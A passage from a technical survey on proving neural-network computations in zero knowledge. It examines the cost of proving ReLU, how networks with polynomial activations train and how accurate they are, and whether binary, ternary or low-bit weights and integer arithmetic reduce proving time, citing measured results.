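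The argument in the thesis doesn't establish this. It relies on a lemma that the proof length is at least of order n · C/log p, where C is the number of logic gates needed to compute the activation on binary numbers. Comparing two numbers takes about log p gates, so the lemma's bound for ReLU is of order n, without the factor of log p. The two statements would agree if the theorem counted bits and the lemma counted field elements, since each field element has about log p bits. But then the theorem would require only a constant number of field elements per ReLU, and the factor of 128 would disappear.

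The proof of the lemma also assumes that if n activations have a short proof, then a single activation has a proportionally short one. This is false for lookup arguments, because many of their constraints come from a table that all the activations share. One ReLU would need the same 131,072 table constraints as 6,000 ReLUs.

A separate proof in the appendix derives its bound from bit decomposition, which it treats as the standard way to find a number's sign, so the bound doesn't apply to other methods. The bound is 256 operations per ReLU for a 256-bit field, yet Guo cites a measured figure of 147 as a match. For softmax and GELU, another common activation function, the thesis's strongest bounds depend on unproved conjectures about circuit size.

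The lookups in *Bionetta* are a practical counterexample. In the 6,000-activation network, which uses a 254-bit field, they take only about 42 constraints per ReLU, including a share of the table. The number of constraints isn't the proof length, but some interactive oracle proofs for R1CS have a length proportional to it. The gap also widens as networks grow, because a network with more ReLUs can share a larger table and split each number into fewer pieces.

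A prover that computes ReLU only by adding and multiplying field elements needs at least on the order of log p multiplications. In the field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1, ReLU is a polynomial of degree at least 2⁶⁰. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so the computation needs at least 60 multiplications. This bound doesn't apply to bit decomposition and lookups, because the prover supplies extra values and the constraints only check them. According to *zkComposer* (2026), current systems typically prove nonlinear activations with extra values and lookups.

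## Can networks with polynomial activations be trained to match ordinary ones?

Ghodsi and colleagues lost little accuracy by using square activations on digit and speech tasks, but their networks had at most three square layers. For years, deeper polynomial networks performed much worse than ReLU networks. They have since caught up on image recognition, but the evidence for language models still comes from small ones.

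### What polynomial networks can represent

In 1993, Leshno and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy only if the activation is not a polynomial. This classical theorem seems to rule out polynomial activations.

Widening a layer doesn't raise the degree of the polynomial it computes. One layer of square activations computes a weighted sum of squares, which has degree two however many neurons the layer has. With a single input, the result is always a parabola. Ali and colleagues derive a formula that gives x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 as the closest parabola to ReLU between −1 and 1. Its largest error on that interval is 1/16, and adding neurons to the layer wouldn't reduce it.

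Each additional square layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L. Ten layers reach degree 1,024, while the number of weights grows only in proportion to L. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, proved that networks of unlimited depth can approximate any continuous function on a compact set using any polynomial activation whose graph is not a straight line. For n inputs and m outputs, n + m + 2 neurons per layer are enough, or n + m + 1 if the activation is x².

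Their proof constructs the network explicitly. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the network only has to compute a suitable polynomial, one multiplication at a time. Two square neurons can multiply two numbers exactly, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Meanwhile, other neurons carry the inputs forward approximately by squaring, since ((1 + hx)² − 1)/2h = x + hx²/2, which is close to x when h is small. With h = 0.001, an input of 3 comes out as 3.0045.

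This construction would work poorly for a prover because it carries a number forward by storing it in the small difference between (1 + hx)² and 1, which takes many extra bits in fixed-point arithmetic. Kidger and Lyons also don't work out how many layers a given accuracy requires. Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training can find them.

### Why training becomes unstable

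Repeated squaring makes numbers above 1 grow and numbers between 0 and 1 shrink. Five squarings take 1.1 to about 21 and 0.9 to about 0.03, while ReLU leaves both unchanged at any depth. After ten squarings, they reach about 2 × 10⁴² and 10⁻⁴⁷, which are too large and too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The weights between layers can rescale the values, but every input passes through the same weights, so weights that keep the values for one input in range can push those for another out of range.

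The gradients, which tell the training algorithm how to change each weight, vary just as widely. Squaring x five times gives x³², whose slope is 32x³¹, or about 614 at x = 1.1 and about 0.03 at x = 0.8.

A polynomial fitted to ReLU avoids this only while its inputs stay inside the interval it was fitted on. Between −5 and 5, the closest parabola is x²/10 + x/2 + 5/16, with a largest error of about 0.31. Outside that interval, the x² term increasingly dominates. An input of 20 gives about 50, and an input of −20 gives about 30, where ReLU would give zero. If the weights passed the 50 on unchanged, the next two layers would turn it into about 279 and then 7,900.

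Fitting over a wider interval makes the polynomial less accurate near zero. A parabola's largest error is 1/16 of the interval's half-width, so one fitted between −50 and 50 is off by about 3.1 at zero. A higher-degree polynomial follows ReLU more closely inside the interval but usually grows even faster outside it.

### Early results on small images

On CIFAR-10, Ali and colleagues found that x² + x was as accurate as ReLU in a network with nine activation layers. On CIFAR-100, which sorts similar pictures into 100 classes instead of ten, the same network reached 64.2% accuracy with ReLU, 55.4% with x² + x, and 46.0% with x². In a network with seven activation layers, x² + x beat ReLU on CIFAR-100 by 55.3% to 54.7%, but 54.7% is a low baseline. Exploding gradients and the size of the finite field kept Ali and colleagues from testing more complex networks.

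Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021), in *Sisyphus*, tried to replace every ReLU in a wider range of networks. They gave the name "escaping activation" to the problem of values leaving the range where a polynomial behaves well. Three of their methods were:

- **Fitting:** They replaced ReLU in a finished network with a fitted polynomial, without retraining. A search chose its degree, from 2 to 9, and the interval.
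- **Imitation:** They trained a network with x² activations, layer by layer, to reproduce the intermediate values of a ReLU network. Then they trained it on the task itself.
- **Imitation with normalisation:** They also rescaled the inputs of each activation, using the smallest and largest values seen in training.

The table gives some of their accuracies in percent. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

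| Dataset and network | ReLU | Fitting | Imitation | Imitation with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet (5 layers) | 99.32 | 99.14 | 99.45 | 99.26 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90.46 | 8.49 | 82.19 | 82.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.21 | 13.64 | diverged | 83.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 74.39 | 1.00 | diverged | 65.17 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 61.59 | 0.5 | diverged | 49.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 91.72 | 90.48 | diverged | 56.93 |

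All three methods worked on digits. On photographs, the best result for ResNet18 was 9 to 12 points below ReLU. Simple fitting lost only 1.2 points in ResNet32, even though it failed completely in the shallower ResNet18. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine whether values escape the range the polynomial was fitted on.

Normalisation made training stable in every case, but values began to go out of range again after training, because the finished network used stored averages of the minimum and maximum and some inputs fell outside them. Using the true maximum would have prevented this, but as Garimella and colleagues point out, a system that can compute a maximum might as well compute ReLU.

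### Keeping values in range

Later methods train the network to avoid large values. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) introduced PILLAR, which adds a penalty to the training objective whenever an activation's input leaves the interval on which the polynomial was fitted. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) combines this penalty with clipping, which cuts off values outside the interval. Clipping requires comparisons, so it is used only during training. The paper also uses distillation, in which the polynomial network learns partly from the outputs of another trained network.

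*AESPA* (Park, 2022) writes ReLU as a sum of standard polynomials and normalises each one separately, so that no term dominates. VGG and ResNet image classifiers using this method were about as accurate as those using ReLU.

*A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Al Hossain and Rahman, 2025) uses a much steeper penalty. An input that exceeds the limit by u adds e^u − 1 to the penalty, which is about 1.7 when u is 1 and 22,000 when u is 10. Such penalties produce huge gradients, so the method caps them.

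The cap does not apply to the parameters of batch normalisation, a common layer that shifts and scales values using averages. Capping those as well often made training diverge. Batch normalisation suits a prover because the averages become constants after training, which makes the layer linear and lets the designer merge it into the neighbouring weights.

With ResNet-18, Al Hossain and Rahman obtained these accuracies:

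| Dataset | ReLU | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64% | 63% | 65% | 66% |

The CIFAR-100 results are less impressive than they look because the ReLU network used for comparison is weak. Garimella and colleagues reached 74.39% with ReLU on the same dataset and type of network, and their x² version, at 65.17%, was more accurate than the degree-2 network here. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did improve over the earlier x² network, from 83.61% to 89%.

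The interval also needs careful tuning. Training diverges if it is too narrow, and the polynomial is a poor substitute for ReLU if it is too wide. Al Hossain and Rahman used limits of 10 to 14 for degree 2 and 35 for degree 8. The finished network does not enforce these limits, so an unusual input could still exceed them.

On CIFAR-10, networks with polynomial activations can now almost match the accuracy of ReLU networks. *Pacifo* (2026) replaces ReLU with a degree-two polynomial, using distillation and layer freezing, which holds some layers fixed while others train. Accuracy fell by 0.01% on MNIST and 0.02% on CIFAR-10.

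### Better starting values

Designers can also reduce instability through their choice of initial weights. They normally choose random weights of a size that keeps both values and gradients steady from layer to layer. This is easy with ReLU because, if its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, it halves the mean square of both the values and the gradients, so a single adjustment to the weights corrects both.

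Squaring multiplies the mean square of the values by 3 and that of the gradients by 4. If the weights keep the values steady, the mean square of the gradients grows by a third in each layer, or about 13-fold over nine layers. For x² + x, the factors are 4 and 5, so the growth over nine layers is about sevenfold. The slower growth may partly explain why Ali and colleagues had more success with x² + x.

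Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025), in *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations*, found starting polynomials for which the two factors are equal. The one of degree three is approximately

F(x) = 0.41 + x/2 + x²/2 + x³/6

and both of its factors are 2.5. Training then adjusts the polynomial's four coefficients along with the weights, which improved accuracy compared with keeping them fixed.

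They tested this cubic on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, averaged 82.22% accuracy over five runs with the cubic. It reached 82.06% with the usual activation, a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU.

Although the activation is a pure polynomial, the network as a whole is not, because ConvNeXt also uses layer normalisation. This divides the values at each position in the image by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the input, so it never becomes a constant as the averages in batch normalisation do.

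### ImageNet with only additions and multiplications

Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) removed that division as well in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*. Their PolyNeXt networks get their nonlinearity from products. A typical layer applies two different weight matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry, (W₁x) ∗ (W₂x). If the two matrices were equal, this would square each entry of W₁x.

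A product takes as many constraints as a square and has sum-check messages of the same length. But with a product, the activation step ends with two claims, one about W₁x and one about W₂x, both at the same random point. The verifier can merge them by picking a random number r and asking for a proof about (W₁ + rW₂)x.

These networks are also prone to instability, because multiplying two large values gives an even larger one. Wang and colleagues multiply each block's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding it to the block's input. The factors start out smaller for the later blocks in each group. In one test, a standard alternative with factors that started at 1 lowered accuracy by 12.8 points. Each group of blocks also receives the outputs of the previous two groups, rather than just the last one. These measures let them train networks of almost 200 layers.

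Most PolyNeXt networks still use layer normalisation. For the fully polynomial versions, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a variant of batch normalisation, so the finished network uses only additions and multiplications. The table compares ImageNet accuracies, including those of two earlier polynomial designs, MONet and DTTN.

| Network | Parameters | Original version | Fully polynomial version |
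|---|---|---|---|
| MONet-T | 10.3 million | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| DTTN-S | 12.3 million | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| PolyNeXt, tiny, convolutional | 6.4 million | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| PolyNeXt, tiny, with attention | 6.5 million | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| PolyNeXt, small, convolutional | 26 million | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The small network's 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet is the best so far for a fully polynomial network, five points above the previous best. It is close to that of ordinary networks of similar size, such as ConvFormer-S18 (83.0%) and ConvNeXt-T (82.1%). Larger PolyNeXt networks reach up to 85.2%, matching the best ordinary network in the comparison, but only with layer normalisation.

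Adding ordinary activations doesn't seem to help these networks. Adding GELU around the products of the tiny convolutional network lowered its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points, while replacing the products with sums lowered it by 22.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier polynomial networks fell short mainly because their training was unstable, and the results support this for image recognition.

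Such a network may still take a lot of computation to prove. Wang and colleagues got better results from deep, narrow networks than from shallow, wide ones. A network with almost 200 layers would have to rescale its numbers dozens of times, which would offset part of the computation saved by avoiding ReLU.

On the other hand, a prover may not need to give up layer normalisation. Wang and colleagues removed it because division takes a lot of computation under homomorphic encryption, but a proof can check a division in much the same way as it checks rescaling. Layer normalisation needs only one divisor for all the values at a position, whereas ReLU needs a comparison for every value. Layer normalisation also adds a multiplication per value, which makes the numbers longer. Still, the version with 83.9% accuracy could be a better choice for a prover than the fully polynomial one.

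### Language models

Many language models already contain layers that are almost polynomial. The widely used SwiGLU layer multiplies the same input by two weight matrices, passes one result through a smooth function based on the exponential, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Without the smooth function, the layer would be bilinear, and PolyNeXt uses the same kind of product.

Researchers tested bilinear layers in language models long before anyone wanted to prove the models' computations. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) compares them with other layers using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. A purely linear model had a perplexity of 115, and a bilinear one had 61. A model with nonlinear gates was about 20 points lower than the bilinear one.

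In transformers, the difference is much smaller. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares six-layer models with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, and SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337 and 1.336, because bilinear layers run faster.

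Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim also tested their cubic, a pure polynomial activation, in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its average loss on new text over five runs was 2.932, slightly better than the 2.961 for GELU, an ordinary activation.

The polynomial activations in larger models have not been pure. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Composition Activations*, argue that pure polynomials tend to perform poorly in deep networks, and combine them with other functions. Their PolyReLU is a polynomial in ReLU(x), so it requires a maximum for every value. Their PolyNorm adds up x, x² and x³ after dividing each by its length, calculated over the whole layer:

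PolyNorm(x) = a₀ + a₁x/‖x‖ + a₂x²/‖x²‖ + a₃x³/‖x³‖

Here x is the list of values in the layer, and the powers apply to each value separately. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens, both activations had a training loss of 2.17, compared with 2.19 for SwiGLU and 2.21 for ReLU. Average accuracy on six tests was 58.68% with PolyNorm and 57.47% with SwiGLU. PolyNorm also did better than SwiGLU in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active at a time.

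Motif Technologies has since used PolyNorm in a released language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens (*Motif 2.6B Technical Report*, 2025). The company chose PolyNorm for its performance in comparison tests, but it might also reduce a prover's work. The model has 32 layers with 8,192 activations each, so with ReLU it would need 262,144 comparisons per token. PolyNorm computes three vector lengths per layer, which takes 96 square roots and divisions per token. The prover would still have to rescale the squares and cubes, which limits the reduction.

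Squared ReLU, or max(x, 0)², is not a polynomial, despite its name. A prover still has to find the sign of every value, as with ReLU, and then square it. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares it with SwiGLU in a type of transformer that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU had the lower loss, and its lead grew with the size of the training run to about 1%, enough to speed up training by an estimated 20–25%. This is little evidence about bilinear layers, because SwiGLU multiplies two linear maps and squared ReLU doesn't. But it shows that small tests can understate the difference between two activations.

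| Activation | Largest model in these tests | Operations that aren't polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layer | about 30 million parameters | none |
| Cubic with learned coefficients | 124 million | none |
| PolyReLU | 1.3 billion | a maximum for every value |
| PolyNorm | 6.9 billion | a square root and a division for each power |
| Squared ReLU | 30 billion | a maximum for every value |

The tests of the two pure polynomials are the smallest in scale. Bilinear layers have some evidence from larger models, since *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* cites 2020 experiments in which they were only marginally worse than SwiGLU.

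A transformer with a polynomial activation still has other parts that are not polynomial. These are normally layer normalisation or something similar, and the softmax in attention, which determines how much each token influences the others. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a fourth power, (s · q + 1)⁴, where q measures how well two positions match and s is a learned factor. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points. The attention weights must still add up to one, which requires dividing by their sum. The fully polynomial version divides by a stored average instead, which probably explains much of its larger loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

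A small model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) comes closer to a fully polynomial language model. It uses bilinear attention, and its only other operation is a division by one number per token, just before the final layer. That number is positive and scales all the next-token scores equally, so it doesn't change which token ranks first, and a proof of the top-ranked token could leave the division out. But the model has just two layers, no feed-forward blocks and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its purpose is to study how networks work internally.

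## Do binary, ternary and other low-bit weights make proofs cheaper?

Besides changing the activation function, a designer can restrict the weights to a few small values. Binary weights are −1 or 1, ternary weights can also be 0, and 4-bit weights are usually the integers from −8 to 7. The "1.58" in the name of the ternary language model BitNet b1.58 is the information in one weight, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Its activations use more bits than its weights; according to *Bitnet.cpp* (2025), training rounds them to 8-bit integers.

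On an ordinary processor, low-bit weights take up less memory, and multiplying by a binary or ternary weight requires only an addition, a subtraction or no operation. But much of the work in a proof doesn't depend on how many bits each weight has.

### Multiplications in R1CS

Narrow weights save no multiplication constraints in R1CS. Public weights need none in the first place, however wide they are.

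If the weights are secret, each product of a weight and an activation takes one constraint, even if the weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. Products with zero weights can't be left out either, because the circuit is public and would reveal which weights are zero.

Secret narrow weights can add constraints, because the prover has to show that they are narrow. A binary weight needs one extra constraint, w × w = 1, and a ternary weight needs two, t = w × w and w × t = w. A neuron with 784 inputs then needs 1,568 constraints for binary weights or 2,352 for ternary ones, instead of 784, not counting its activation function.

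A provider could prove these checks once, when it publishes the commitment to its weights, instead of repeating them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that relies on every committed weight lying between −127 and 127. For a secret model, one range proof per release would establish this. Without that proof, a dishonest provider could commit to a huge weight and make the sums wrap around.

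### Smaller sums and smaller fields

Narrow weights do make the sums smaller. For a neuron with 1,024 inputs and 8-bit activations, the ranges are:

| Weights | Largest possible sum | Bits, with sign | 16-bit pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary or ternary | 130,048 | 18 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 1,040,384 | 21 | 2 |
| 8-bit | 16,516,096 | 25 | 2 |
| 16-bit | 4,261,282,816 | 33 | 3 |

Going from 8-bit to ternary weights saves seven constraints per ReLU or rescaling with bit decomposition, even when the weights are public. It saves nothing with lookups in 16-bit pieces, because the values shrink from 25 bits to 18 and still take two pieces.

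Smaller sums also allow a smaller field. Older systems based on elliptic curves use fields of about 256 bits, while many recent ones use 31 to 64 bits. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a processor needs several narrower operations for each 256-bit multiplication. An element of a 31-bit field fits in a single machine word.

Solberg uses the field with p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, where values must stay between about −1.07 billion and 1.07 billion. The table shows how many products a sum can contain before it might wrap around:

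| Weights | 8-bit activations | 12-bit activations | 16-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary or ternary | 8,388,608 | 520,446 | 32,512 |
| 4-bit | 1,048,576 | 65,055 | 4,064 |
| 8-bit | 66,052 | 4,098 | 256 |
| 16-bit | 256 | 15 | 0 |

The longest sums in the linear layers of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, contain 13,824 products. With 8-bit weights, these sums fit only if the activations have at most 10 bits. With ternary weights, they still fit when the activations have 16 bits. If weights and activations both have 16 bits, even a single product can be too large.

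The practical limits are lower because the equations for rescaling contain other terms. Solberg keeps the sums in linear layers below 2²⁹, about half the theoretical limit, and a sum of 13,824 products of ternary weights and 16-bit activations would still fit. A prover can split a sum that is too long and rescale the parts separately, as Sable does in attention with blocks of 4,096 positions, but each output then needs more rescaling.

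### Commitments to small values

Whether low-bit weights reduce the work of committing depends on the type of commitment. One common type multiplies each committed value by its own point on an elliptic curve and sums the results. For a ternary weight, the prover only has to add the point, subtract it or skip it, while an 8-bit weight generally takes several additions.

Hash-based commitments don't have this advantage. Sable, for example, treats the committed values as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points as it has coefficients. The results are full-size field elements even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, and the prover has to hash all of them. Xia and colleagues cite a time of 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and prove one of its values. The data was about 1.1 gigabytes, or four bytes per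 coefficient.

A 31-bit field element can hold 19 ternary weights. Packing them would shorten the commitment, but the matrix product uses each weight separately, so the prover would also have to supply the separate weights and prove that they match the packed ones.

The provider commits to the weights only once per model, but each proof must commit to new activations and remainders. Ternary weights don't make these values ternary. Each proof must also open the commitment to the weights, which means proving the value, at a random point, of the polynomial that encodes them. Xia and colleagues measured this step in proofs of fine-tuning, where most of the weights stay fixed. The opening took nearly the same time for inputs of 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew. Any saving on the weights therefore matters most for short inputs.

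### Skipping zeros in sum-check

In the standard form of sum-check, the prover gains nothing from small values after the first round. When the verifier sends a random number r, the prover replaces each pair of neighbouring values w₀ and w₁ with (1 − r)w₀ + rw₁. If w₀ = 1 and w₁ = −1, the result is 1 − 2r, which is as large as any other field element. Sable's prover uses 31-bit numbers in the first round and then switches to elements of about 124 bits, because a 31-bit field offers too few random numbers for security. Solberg cites other algorithms that do most of the work in the small field when the values are small, but Sable doesn't use them.

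Before sum-check starts on a linear layer, the prover has to collapse the weight matrix, and narrow weights help there. In 2024, Li, Liang and Dong, in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, proposed SpaGKR, a protocol that skips zero weights, with a version called SpaGKR-LS for linear layers. For a layer y = Wx with m outputs and n inputs, the prover takes three steps:

1. It uses the verifier's random point r to compute a coefficient β(r, c) for each output c.
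2. For each input a, it multiplies the weights that apply to a by these coefficients and adds up the products: h(a) = Σ_c β(r, c) · W(c, a).
3. It runs sum-check on Σ_a h(a) · x(a), which has only n terms.

Only the second step goes through all mn weights. The prover can skip every zero there, and for weights of 1 and −1 it just adds or subtracts the coefficient. Unlike in R1CS, skipping zeros doesn't reveal where they are, because the prover sends the same messages either way.

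Li and colleagues count the operations, writing N for the number of non-zero weights:

| Method | Additions | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| No zeros skipped | mn + 5n + log₂ m − 10 | mn + 6n + 2m − 14 |
| Zeros skipped | N + 5n + log₂ m − 10 | N + 6n + 2m − 14 |
| Zeros skipped, ternary weights | N + 5n + log₂ m − 10 | 6n + 2m − 14 |

Their example is a layer with 512 outputs, 1,024 inputs and 90% zeros, where an addition takes one unit of time and a multiplication takes ten. The layer takes 5.84 million units without skipping zeros, 653,000 with skipping, and 129,000 with both skipping and ternary weights. Skipping zeros makes it about nine times faster, and avoiding multiplications makes it about five times faster again, for a 45-fold gain overall. They recommend BitNet as the standard choice for zero-knowledge machine learning.

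The assumption of 90% zeros is optimistic. Pittet, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, a study of ordinary inference, report that ternary language models often have 50% to 90% zeros. The formulas give these totals for other shares:

| Share of zeros | General weights, zeros skipped | Ternary weights, zeros skipped | Gain from 5.84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 653,000 | 129,000 | 45-fold |
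| 50% | 2.96 million | 339,000 | 17-fold |
| None, as with binary weights | 5.84 million | 601,000 | 10-fold |

The gain also depends on how many units a multiplication takes. If it takes three instead of ten, the gain from ternary weights is 27-fold when 90% of them are zero and sevenfold when 50% are.

The baseline is also too easy to beat, because it counts a full multiplication for every weight, even an 8-bit one. An 8-bit weight consists of a sign and seven binary digits. The prover could add up the coefficients separately for each digit position and then combine the seven totals by doubling. If half of the digits are ones, this takes about 3.5 additions per weight and lowers the original layer's total to about 1.9 million units. With ternary weights, the total is 15 times smaller than that if 90% of the weights are zero, and six times smaller if 50% are.

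### Longer inputs and the rest of the proof

Li and colleagues count the work for a single input vector. A language model processes a vector for every token, and a prover can handle them all in one matrix product. Sable, for instance, covers the prompt and the whole reply in one pass. When it does this, the prover has to collapse the matrix of activations as well as the matrix of weights. Collapsing the weights takes the same work as before, but the work on the activations grows with the number of tokens, and ternary weights don't reduce it.

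Extending the count to more tokens, at the same prices, gives these gains for the layer:

| Tokens | Gain with 90% zeros | Gain with 50% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45-fold | 17-fold |
| 16 | 20-fold | 12-fold |
| 128 | 4.6-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 2,048 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |

At 2,048 tokens, nearly all of the remaining work is on the activations, so the share of zeros hardly matters.

These are still operation counts, and Li and colleagues call theirs a "paper-pencil analysis". The survey by Peng and colleagues wrongly reports the 45-fold figure as a speedup in proof time. Computers also handle scattered zeros inefficiently. In tests by Pittet and colleagues, multiplication using one of the sparse formats in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, was slower on a processor than ordinary multiplication, even with 90% zeros.

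The count also leaves out activation functions, rescaling, and commitments and their openings, which can take up most of the proving time. *Certified but Private* breaks down the proving time for a digit classifier with three layers of 20 neurons. Lookups took 43.59 of the 45.08 seconds and matrix products took 0.35 seconds, so removing the matrix products entirely would make proving less than 1% faster. The proportions may differ for plain inference, because this system proves bounds on the network's outputs rather than a single output.

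### Boolean circuits and binary fields

Binary networks might be better suited to a proof system that works on bits. In the smallest binary field, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. The proof system Binius uses larger fields built from this one.

Suppose a neuron has 1,024 binary weights and 1,024 binary activations, with −1 stored as 0. The product of a weight and an activation is 1 if the two bits are equal, so it can be computed with only XOR and a constant. Computing all 1,024 products this way requires no multiplications, even if the weights are secret.

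The prover then has to count the ones, which is harder in a binary field because it requires carrying. A full adder turns three bits of the same place value into two bits and uses one AND. Reducing 1,024 bits to an 11-bit total takes about 1,013 of these adders. In a prime field, by contrast, the products take 1,024 multiplications and the sum takes none. The two counts are almost the same, but the binary field's operations are on single bits.

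This advantage shrinks if only the weights are binary. Each secret weight then determines whether an integer is added or subtracted, as in the secure-computation system *XONN* (2019). With 8-bit activations, the neuron must add 1,024 eight-bit numbers, which takes more than 8,000 ANDs. BitNet b1.58 has 8-bit activations, so it doesn't fit a binary field particularly well.

### Measured proving times from 8 to 24 bits

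Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, measured how the width of the numbers affects a complete proof. They modified DeepProve, a sum-check-based prover for language models, so that they could set the widths of weights, activations and lookup tables separately. Then they proved three sizes of GPT-2 on inputs of 16 tokens, three times for each setting. The average proving times in seconds include these:

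| Weights | Activations | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 104.5 | 222.4 | 525.6 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 102.7 | 221.2 | 524.6 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 106.3 | 228.3 | 545.6 |

Halving the width of the weights saved less than 2%. Halving the width of the activations made the proofs 2% to 4% slower.

The bit width had little effect because the prover performs the same number of field operations and lookups at either width. The number of values matters much more. Going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time for GPT-2 Small from 73 to 126 seconds.

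The bit width would start to matter if the sums no longer fitted in the field, because the prover would then have to split each integer across several field elements, which would multiply the number of operations. Proving time therefore stays nearly flat up to a certain width and then jumps. Going from 16 to 8 bits saves a lot of proving time only if it avoids this jump or lets the prover switch to a smaller field, and neither happened in these tests.

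Lookup tables have a similar threshold. Yoon and colleagues varied the tables for GELU and for the exponential in softmax in GPT-2 Small:

| Input width of both tables | Rows per table | Proving time | Time spent on these tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 104.8 s | 0.5 s |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 103.3 s | 0.6 s |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 102.7 s | 1.3 s |
| 24 bits | 16,777,216 | 265.5 s | 103.8 s |

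The work of a lookup argument grows with both the number of table rows and the number of lookups. The proof contains 17 to 18 million lookups, of which only 823,000 are for GELU and the exponential. Most of the others are probably range checks. With 24-bit inputs, each table has about as many rows as the proof has lookups, but with 16-bit inputs the tables are tiny in comparison, so shrinking them further saves almost no work.

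The threshold therefore rises with the size of the computation. Sable uses a single table with 67 million rows, which would account for most of the work in a proof of GPT-2 Small. But its proof of a 32-billion-parameter model with an input of 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, or roughly 10,000 per row.

Yoon and colleagues did not test anything below 8 bits, and the prover they used, DeepProve, treated an 8-bit weight like any other field element. Their results therefore don't rule out a gain for a prover that skips zeros and avoids multiplications, as SpaGKR is meant to.

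### Integers instead of floating-point numbers

Replacing floating-point numbers with integers saves far more proving time than narrowing the integers. Yoon and colleagues compared 16-bit integers with floating-point numbers for the seven weight matrices in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, applied to a single token. The integer proofs took 95 seconds in total. Floating-point proofs would take an estimated 33.9 hours, about 1,280 times as long, or 67 days for all 48 blocks. Every floating-point operation needs its own constraints for exponents and rounding, while a prover can sum integers exactly and rescale once at the end.

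Yoon and colleagues extrapolated the floating-point figure from proofs of eight columns of each matrix, assuming that the time grows in proportion to the number of columns. The same assumption would greatly overestimate the time for integers. Eight columns took 1.1 seconds, which would imply 714 seconds for a matrix with 5,120 columns, but the full proof took 11.9 seconds. Floating-point proof time is probably closer to proportional, because every operation has its own constraints, but part of it may also be fixed. For the eight columns proved with both methods, floating point took 17 to 31 times as long as integers and used 73 to 139 times as much memory.

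### Which numbers can be narrow

Weights tolerate low precision better than activations do. Yoon and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of nine trained language models without retraining them. Perplexity rose by no more than about 20% with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but it rose more than tenfold for most of the models with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Those models generally needed 12- or 14-bit activations.

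A designer who wants to stay within a 31-bit field should therefore narrow the weights first. In sums of 13,824 products, 8-bit weights don't leave room for 12-bit activations, but 4-bit weights do, and ternary weights leave room for 16-bit activations. In a prover like DeepProve, this extra room could be a bigger benefit of ternary weights than the simpler multiplications.

Some of the activations' sensitivity comes from the scales. Yoon and colleagues fixed one scale per tensor in advance, so the few tokens with very large values determined the precision for all the others. When they instead chose a new scale for each token in a test with 12-bit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on web text fell from 17.30 to 9.13, almost the same as the original model's 9.12. They warn that choosing scales at run time can greatly increase the computation a proof needs.

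Sable scales each token's activations separately, but only by powers of two, and the prover proves that it picked the smallest power that fits. Using 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs to the matrix products raised the perplexity of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B by 8.3%. BitNet instead trains the model with 8-bit activations from the start.

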